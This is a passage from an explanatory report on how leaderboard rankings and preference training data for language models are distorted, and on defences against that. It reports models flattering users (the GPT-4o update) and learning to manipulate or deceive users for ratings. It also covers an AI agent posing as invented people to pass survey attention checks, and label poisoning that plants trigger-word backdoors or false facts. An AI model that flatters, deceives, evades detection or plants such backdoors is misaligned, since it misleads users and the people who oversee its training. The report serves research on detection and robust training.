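The best-documented distortions of Arena's ranking involved no false votes. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and submitted a version of one of them, Maverick, to the leaderboard. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its name there included the word "Experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released. When they tried the public version, they found it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the Arena version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

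Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which its answers were consistently longer and more engaging. Arena said that Meta had tuned the model to appeal to human voters and that the submission did not match what it expected from developers. Meta replied that it had been exploring ways to optimise a model for chat and had never hidden this. Every vote could have come from a real person who honestly preferred the answer. No filter for false votes would have helped, because the ranking correctly measured people's preferences, but for a model they couldn't get.

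Within weeks, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few large companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under codenames. Meta alone tested 27 in the month before Llama 4. Each company saw its versions' scores privately and could release only the highest-scoring one.

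Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 50 identical copies of a model. Their scores will differ slightly by chance, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 2.25 standard deviations too high on average. A model with a few thousand votes has a margin of error of about 10 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, so the best copy would gain around 11 points from luck. With 27 copies, the gain would be about 10 points.

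Arena, then called LMArena, put the effect at the same size. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, calls it minimal, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It does shrink that way if enough new votes arrive. If a model keeps its 3,000 test votes and gains another 3,000 after release, the error halves to between 5 and 6 points, and after 27,000 new votes it is about 1 point. But whether the gain is minimal depends on what the score is for. Near the top of the board, 11 points could raise a model three or four places at launch, when a developer most wants to announce a good rank.

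The two sides also disagreed about a test in which Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,054. Arena objected that the difference was noise, because the margins of error, around 20 points or more each, overlapped. That is true, but a developer who picks the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

Larger gains are possible when the versions differ. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing many versions raised the best score by more than 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that any substantial gain on the real site had to come from a better model. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people like best. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive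 thing." The Llama 4 episode shows the weakness in this argument, since the version people liked best was not the one Meta had released to the public.

### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more of Arena's data than others. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of it, Google's 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, 29.7% together. Models from OpenAI or Google had a daily sampling rate of up to 34%, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

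More battles give a developer more examples of what Arena's users ask and prefer. To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by an AI model rather than human voters, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. It does suggest that Arena data helps a model answer the kinds of questions people ask there.

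Part of the dispute is about definitions. Arena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own statistics gave 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity for, and that it showed leading models more often to give users a better experience.

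Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena countered that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere did no private testing before this study and submitted those models to measure the advantage it gives. Their stake in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, but Arena does not dispute the main facts, which are that Meta tested 27 versions and that developers could keep poor scores private.

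Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. They also wanted it to retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose the battles that would reduce uncertainty fastest, and list all the models it had removed.

Arena adopted some of this. According to the policy it published in April 2026, Arena kept a public list of retired models. If a model's votes came from before its release, Arena marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. A developer offering a model on Arena before its general release had to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical, and Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard if the public version differed. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

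The policy still lets every developer test several private versions, subject to capacity, and withdraw any of them. Arena shares those results only with the developer. A company can therefore try many versions and release the one voters like best. The preliminary label is the main warning to readers that luck may have inflated its score.

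## Are the people paid to compare answers doing it themselves?

Arena's voters are volunteers, but much of the preference data that developers train on comes from people paid to compare answers. Many earn a fixed sum per task, so a rater who lets a chatbot pick the better answer can finish sooner and earn more per hour.

Developers find raters in two main ways. On crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, people choose short tasks from a list and earn a small fee for each. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. For larger or more specialised projects, developers use contractors that recruit and supervise the workers, such as Mercor or Outlier (a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI).

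The work varies between projects. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers. Each worker reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers. In other projects, workers only choose between answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which raters from Prolific compared two answers on a five-point scale, from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". Two ordinary raters and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs, and the average rater judged about 180.

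Three checks are common. Attention questions have an obvious answer, such as a particular box that the question tells the rater to tick. Agreement checks compare raters who judged the same pair, and time checks flag raters who finish implausibly fast. All three predate chatbots and work best against people who click at random. A rater who copies a competent chatbot's answers will pass the first check and may do better than honest raters on the second.

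### How many paid workers use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a text classifier to detect AI use. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used AI, but warned that chatbots might be less suited to other tasks.

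More recent figures vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%). They flagged one person in 50 in a longer version on Prolific, and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have worked together.

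*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate on Prolific. Keystroke records from 928 participants, collected between May and July 2025, suggested that about 9% had submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

These studies measured written answers, and no public study appears to have measured how often paid raters let AI choose between two answers. There is good evidence that some do. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which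 employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it. None of this gives a rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many cases they miss.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. These votes are also false, and a detector that checks only for AI use would miss them.

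Researchers who collect data from crowd workers often can't tell how much of it is AI-generated. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers' use of AI. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

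### Rented accounts and spam

Some workers use accounts that other people registered. Outlier pays workers according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or the United States can be worth much more than one in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups in which people trade such accounts. Some workers buy an account outright, while others work through someone else's under a false location and split the pay with its owner.

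AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as an account owner offering workers 40% of the earnings, and six people in Kenya responded. One said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters could not confirm most of these claims, and when they tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor guide to the number of working accounts. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and uses behavioural signals to detect fraud.

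Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI-training accounts. It also cites internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years and had barred people in some countries from certain projects. *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, AllMind's summary of an investigation by the magazine Inc., says internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe Scale AI contractors submitting gibberish and AI-generated text while working on Google's models.

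A developer that pays for the opinions of Spanish speakers or mathematicians may get someone else's if workers rent out their accounts, even if the renter reads both answers carefully and chooses honestly. One person with several accounts could also supply all the supposedly independent judgments of the same pair of answers. Survey companies have the same problem. Leib Litman of CloudResearch, which recruits survey participants, found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He concluded that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

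### An AI agent that answers surveys

Software can also do the whole job without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers online surveys, built by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. One part of the agent reads the survey page and enters answers in a way that resembles a person using a mouse and keyboard. The other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), decides what to answer. For each survey, the model takes on an invented person's age, education, income and other traits, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

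Westwood had an AI agent pose as 300 invented people and gave each one 20 attention questions. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 answers, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some survey designers try to expose AI with tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing a program in an old computer language. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, and Westwood cites $1.50 as a standard payment for a respondent.

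The agent could also push results in a chosen direction. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, the share of its invented voters who backed the party's 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38% to 97%, while their stated party affiliation hardly changed. As on a leaderboard, a few false votes can change the leader when the race is close. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased respondents could have changed who led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

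To save time, Westwood produced most of the answers with the language model alone, without running the part that operates the page. The 99.8% therefore shows that a model can answer attention questions, but it is weak evidence that the agent's mouse movements and typing would get past a detector. Westwood did, however, show the full system completing surveys on a commercial platform.

His critics focused on this gap. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he treated three different problems as one: people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform unaided. An agent of the last kind would need a credible account history and would have to avoid suspicion over many surveys, which Westwood did not test. They also complain that he withheld his code. He published the code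 that generates the answers but held back the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. Submission is the step in dispute, so outsiders can't settle the argument with what he released. The critics disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter in May 2026.

Prolific also funded a study of how common such agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people. Even the MTurk cases therefore looked more like old-fashioned scripts than AI agents.

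A second 2026 preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, is less reassuring. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If human remote workers fail as often as people tested in person, and the tests catch every agent, agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants. But remote workers may be more careless, which would make these estimates too high. The two studies used different tests, and neither studied preference raters.

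### What gives AI use away

In Prolific's own trial, its detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With so few people tested, the true false-positive rate could still be around 2%, so the few detections outside MTurk may all have been false alarms. The trial also used only five agents, one of them built by Prolific. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the results because Prolific had not let outside researchers use the detector.

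CloudResearch similarly claims that mouse movements and timing reveal AI respondents with 100% accuracy "under current conditions." It has offered $50,000 in an open, MIT-run competition to see whether anyone can build an agent that evades detection. The offer is sensible because testing ordinary agents reveals little about agents designed to avoid being caught. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against such agents.

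Even a perfect agent detector would miss a person who asks a chatbot and enters its answer by hand, because the mouse movements are human. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users clicked about as often as other participants, averaging 72 clicks compared with 69. They also took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although this difference could be due to chance. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath's survey who had noticed AI use, 28 listed unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Flagging fast responses catches careless work but may miss answers copied from a chatbot.

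Switching between browser tabs was not a much better sign. A rule based on frequent switching matched Xu and Malkin's main classification 80% of the time, but labelling everyone honest would have matched it 77% of the time. Xu and Malkin learned more from copying and pasting, as long as they looked at what people pasted, because nearly a third of participants copied or pasted something at least once, often for innocent reasons.

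Human readers were fairly good at spotting AI use in the written answers. Two researchers judged the answers separately, and the main method had also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. They passed 11 participants whom the method had flagged and suspected six whom it had not. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so these figures measure agreement between the two methods, not detection rates.

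Trying to stop workers from using AI can produce a different kind of bad data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

### Why a choice reveals less than an essay

A detector can examine a written answer's vocabulary and length and how the rater entered it, but a choice between two answers leaves only a click. A rater can read a chatbot's choice on a phone and then make the same click as an honest rater.

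A rater's choices can help show whether they are copying a chatbot, but only over many comparisons. Suppose that honest raters pick the same answer as a particular chatbot 80% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with experts in the early Arena study, and that raters who copy the chatbot match the operator's own run of it 95% of the time, since a chatbot doesn't always give the same verdict twice. A single match is then almost no evidence of copying. After 20 comparisons, flagging everyone with at least 19 matches would catch 74% of the copiers and wrongly flag 7% of the honest raters. After 100 comparisons, a threshold of 90 matches would catch 99% of the copiers and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the honest raters.

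Real raters are harder to tell apart. The operator may not know which chatbot a rater uses, and some people's tastes resemble a chatbot's. An honest rater who agrees with the chatbot 90% of the time would be flagged more often than not after 100 comparisons. Someone who uses AI for only a few of the harder pairs would probably pass.

Asking raters to explain their choices, as Project Lily does, gives reviewers some text to read, but a chatbot can write the explanation too. According to the internal guidance that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI projects should not use automated AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead.

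### Agreement that looks like quality

If several people independently choose the same answer, they have probably noticed something real about it. Operators therefore tend to trust raters who agree with the others. This reasoning fails when raters copy their choices from a chatbot, because the same chatbot will often give them the same choice. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and similar features. Separate runs agreed with each other more than crowd workers or trained annotators did.

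Suppose ten people rate the same pairs of answers, and any two honest raters agree 70% of the time. Four of the ten start copying one chatbot. The four now agree with each other 95% of the time and, if the chatbot's choices are fairly typical, still agree with the honest raters 70% of the time. Average agreement across the group rises from 70% to 73%, so the data seem to have improved. Each copier agrees with the rest of the group 78% of the time, compared with 70% for each honest rater, so an operator who removed the raters with the lowest agreement would remove the honest ones first.

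Zhang and colleagues designed a score that corrects for this. The operator has a chatbot judge the same pairs and groups them by its verdict. Within each group, the score compares how often two raters agree about the same pair with how often they would agree if their choices came from different pairs:

$$S = P(\text{agree on the same pair}) - P(\text{agree on different pairs})$$

If honest raters choose answer A in 75% of the pairs where the chatbot preferred A, their choices on different pairs would match 62.5% of the time by chance. If two honest raters agree 80% of the time on the same pair, their score is the difference, 17.5 points, which reflects things both people noticed and the chatbot didn't. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A every time and matches an honest rater 75% of the time on the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero.

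The researchers tested this on the Prolific preference data by replacing the answers of up to 20% of the raters with GPT-4's choices and adding other raters who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where guessing gives 50%. Their method averaged 85%, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. Each alternative scored 45% or lower in a tenth of the runs, meaning it tended to rank cheats above original raters, as in the example with ten people.

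The method worked best when the operator's chatbot was the same model the cheaters had used. It also needs several people to judge the same pair. Paid projects can arrange this, but an Arena battle normally has only one voter.

Copied choices also make the data less varied. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI answers covered more themes than the others but were more alike in wording and meaning. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the other 153 participants. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* also found AI-written answers more uniform and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed. In preference data, many raters would appear to have the same taste. If a third of raters copy a chatbot that favours long answers, a model trained on their choices can learn the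 same preference.

Some developers use AI labels on purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference dataset combining human judgments with labels from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gilardi and colleagues put the cost of a ChatGPT label at under 0.3 cents, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. A developer who knows which labels came from AI can compare them with the human ones and decide how much weight to give each. When a paid rater secretly copies a chatbot's judgment, the developer pays the human rate for an AI label and records it as a person's opinion.

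## What do false preferences do to a model trained on them?

False labels can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. They do much more damage if they consistently favour one brand, opinion or style. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but consistent ones add up, and training can then exaggerate the resulting bias.

### From one label to a changed model

Training a reward model reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly its scores for a preference pair fit the label. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, give the usual loss for one pair:

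$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would choose the answer labeled as chosen, on a scale without the chess conventions. If both answers score the same, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If someone reverses the label on that second pair, the model still scores the better answer 2 points higher, but that answer is now labeled as rejected, so the loss rises to 2.13.

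Training pushes the two scores apart or together in proportion to the error in the model's prediction. Because the model already predicts the true label, a false label narrows the 2-point gap with a push of 0.88, more than seven times the 0.12 push with which the true label widens it.

Those two pushes sum to 1 whatever the gap, so reversing a label always changes the push by the same amount. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their simplified chatbot scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and each reversed label shifts its training by a fixed amount in a direction set by the two answers. Shifts in the same direction add up. The minimum number of labels an attacker must reverse grows in proportion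 to how strongly the honest data push the model away from the attacker's goal. In more complex models, the effect of one label also depends on the model's current state.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one answer recommends a brand of running shoe and the other doesn't. Honest raters don't care about the brand and choose each kind of answer 500 times, so the brand earns no extra score. If 100 more raters choose at random, one side will typically gain a lead of about 10 votes, for example 555 to 545 in the brand's favor. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they match the share of votes, which gives the brand an advantage of 0.018 points. If the 100 extra raters all choose the brand, the votes are 600 to 500 and its advantage is 0.18, ten times as large. With 10,000 extra raters, the lead from coordinated votes would be 100 times the typical lead from random ones.

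Random labels still do some harm. If 80% of honest raters prefer one answer and 10% of all labels are random, that answer stays ahead, but the recorded preference for it falls to 77% and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21.

The next stage of training can turn a small advantage in score into a large change in behaviour. The developer adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, a score advantage of Δ changes the odds of a kind of answer as follows, where β is the strength of the penalty:

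$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the original chatbot recommended the brand in 5% of its answers about running shoes. The coordinated votes multiply the odds by about 6, so the brand now appears in 25% of answers. The random votes would raise the share only to about 6%. Real training rarely reaches this ideal balance, and the reward model may not separate the brand from everything else in an answer. Even under the formula, something the chatbot almost never writes stays rare after its odds are multiplied by six.

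### Experiments with corrupted labels

Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest raters in an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs, where the raters' job was to pick the less harmful of two answers. The false labels favoured the more harmful answer, but only when the prompt contained a secret word. Their aim was a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until someone uses the word. The researchers then measured how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher:

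| Share of pairs corrupted | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 false pairs were enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't drop, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

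The chatbot trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. In this second stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose which answers to reward. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were false. A share of 3% was enough if the chatbot trained on the prompts twice, but that backdoor was less effective. It was also enough if the false labels all concerned one harmful topic, but that backdoor spread little to other topics. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both stages used the same prompts, so the threshold could be higher or lower elsewhere.

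In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 open models trained with DPO. In one test, they altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen company or political subject whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. Averaged over four such subjects, the increase in how often a trained model mentioned the subject ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally.

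Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for 14 billion and 54 for 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. A share of false data that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another. The attacker in this test had more power than a rater has, because the attack changed the text of the answers as well as the labels.

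### Planting facts through ordinary feedback

Chatbot users have less control than paid raters. They can write a prompt and give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested whether this was enough to teach a model something false. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings, trying to make the model treat an invented animal as real.

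Before training, the model picked the false claim over the true one in about 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. When the researchers let the attacker write the answers too, it chose the false claim 97% of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings, of which 10% to 40% were false, it answered from its earlier training. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the invented claims in 16% of answers. Choosing the false option in a quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model will state the claim in its own answers to users.

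It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After training, it left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to overturn what it knows. This fits the odds formula, since a behaviour that already appears sometimes starts from higher odds. The two versions of the paper differ on how much false data the attack on code took. Both give a success rate of 53% on two-choice questions, but the first reports using 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000 and the revision reports 200 out of 2,000.

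The researchers also planted false financial headlines and varied the amount of honest feedback. With 1,000 false ratings, the model preferred the false headline 85% of the time when there were 2,000 honest ratings and 73% when there were 10,000. It had done so 27% and 32% of the time with no false ratings. The honest ratings diluted the attack only slightly because they were about other subjects. In the shoe example, likewise, a million pairs about cooking would do little to offset 100 false votes for a brand. (The revised paper describes the 73% result as one false rating per 100 honest ones, but by the first version's numbers it was one per ten.)

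*LLM Hypnosis* (2026 revision) reports that the effect persists under DPO but is much smaller. The false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

These experiments used small open models and at most 10,000 honest ratings. A popular chatbot could collect far more, and its developer may screen them. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and say they contacted major developers about the problem.

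### A chatbot that flattered its users

Honest feedback can push a model in an unwanted direction too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

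According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

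OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone cast false votes. The users who liked being flattered were expressing real preferences, so a filter for false votes would have kept their ratings. The episode is evidence that user feedback can change a model used by the public, which the laboratory experiments could not show. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update changed how the model handled memory and recent information. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

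OpenAI's checks had missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. User approval is a poor test of whether a model has learned to please users too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

Feedback can also teach models worse behaviour than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes training models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An honest majority doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a model can learn to treat some users differently from others.

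### Which developers use these votes

OpenAI has said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used, how heavily it weighted them or whether it screened them for manipulation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many false ratings it would take to change ChatGPT.

Arena's policy says it shares conversation data with developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. The policy doesn't say what developers do with the data or whether they check it for false votes. If developers train on the votes, false votes cast to raise one model's rank could also teach other models to imitate that model, even if nobody intended that.

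### Filtering out doubtful labels

Good scores on standard tests aren't enough to show that new training data is safe, because the corrupted models in the experiments above kept their normal scores. A harmful dataset can even raise those scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built training sets with 2% to 10% corrupted examples for two small models. Benchmark scores rose in all 30 of their tests, yet the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of the cases designed to trigger it. The corrupted examples contained false answers rather than false preferences, so these percentages don't carry over to votes.

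Checking the labels themselves is more direct. A developer can ask a second rater to judge each pair, then discard the pairs on which the two raters disagree. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are false, and the second rater agrees with 75% of the true labels and 25% of the false ones. The filter removes 375 false labels and 2,375 true ones, a quarter of the honest data. The false share falls from 5% to 1.7%, but the rating work doubles.

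Keeping only the labels that a second rater agrees with doesn't reduce the share of false labels on pairs where honest raters are evenly split. The second rater will reject half of the true labels and half of the false ones, so the false share will stay at 5%. The filter will also remove more labels from honest people with unusual tastes than from people who agree with the majority, so the trained model will reflect unusual tastes less.

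Using a chatbot as the second rater is cheaper, but it can increase the share of copied labels if some of the original raters copied their choices from a similar chatbot. Suppose a tenth of the labels are copies, and the checking chatbot agrees with 95% of them and 80% of the honest labels. If only the labels it agrees with are kept, copies make up nearly 12% of the remaining data.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

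A developer can keep all the labels and build into the loss an assumption that a fixed share of them is wrong. A label that contradicts the model's scores then has less influence, because it may be one of the wrong ones. With an assumed share of 10%, the false label's push in the opening example with the 2-point gap falls from 0.88 to 0.43, while the true label's falls only from 0.12 to 0.10. However, an honest rater with an unusual opinion loses just as much influence as a dishonest one.

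This correction can backfire against coordinated votes. In the shoe example, honest raters are indifferent, so their votes provide no evidence that the other labels are false. The correction treats the 600-to-500 split as a real preference partly hidden by random errors, and increases the brand's advantage from 0.18 to 0.23.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents two training methods that defend against deliberate attacks. According to the paper, earlier work on robust training mainly addressed random errors and shifts in the data. Both new methods measure how different the two answers in each pair are, because reversing a label has the largest effect when the answers are very different. One method removes the pairs whose answers differ most and the other gives them less weight, and neither tries to identify which labels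 are false.

The researchers tested both methods on 160,000 pairs from Reddit with 30% of the labels reversed, far more than they expect in practice. They measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means identical. When the attacker had reversed the most different pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064. This test was unusually favourable because the defence removed exactly the pairs the attacker had changed.

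Removing suspect pairs or giving them less weight helped only slightly against an attacker who chose labels to steer the model towards a particular goal. With only an ordinary penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the distance was 0.130. Removing pairs as well reduced it to 0.118, and giving them less weight instead reduced it to 0.123.

Both methods require the developer to set an upper limit on the number of false labels. The mathematical guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the developer loses good data if it is too high. In further tests on three datasets, versions of both methods that included the penalty did better than standard DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The main tests also used a simple scoring model rather than a full chatbot, and measured changes in behaviour without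 judging whether the answers were good.

### Limiting the influence of each rater

One rater has the most influence in a small group, where each person supplies a larger share of the data. The Anthropic conversations that Chiang and colleagues counted came from 143 people, so the average person supplied 0.7% of them, more than the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. About seven average raters would have to work together to supply the 5% that corrupted the chatbot.

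A developer could cap each person's contribution at, say, 500 conversations. No one could then supply 0.5% of a dataset of that size, but the original 143 people would provide at most 71,500 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The developer would have to recruit more than 500 additional raters to replace the rest. The developer could instead give prolific raters' labels less weight, which keeps all the data but reduces the influence of the most experienced people.

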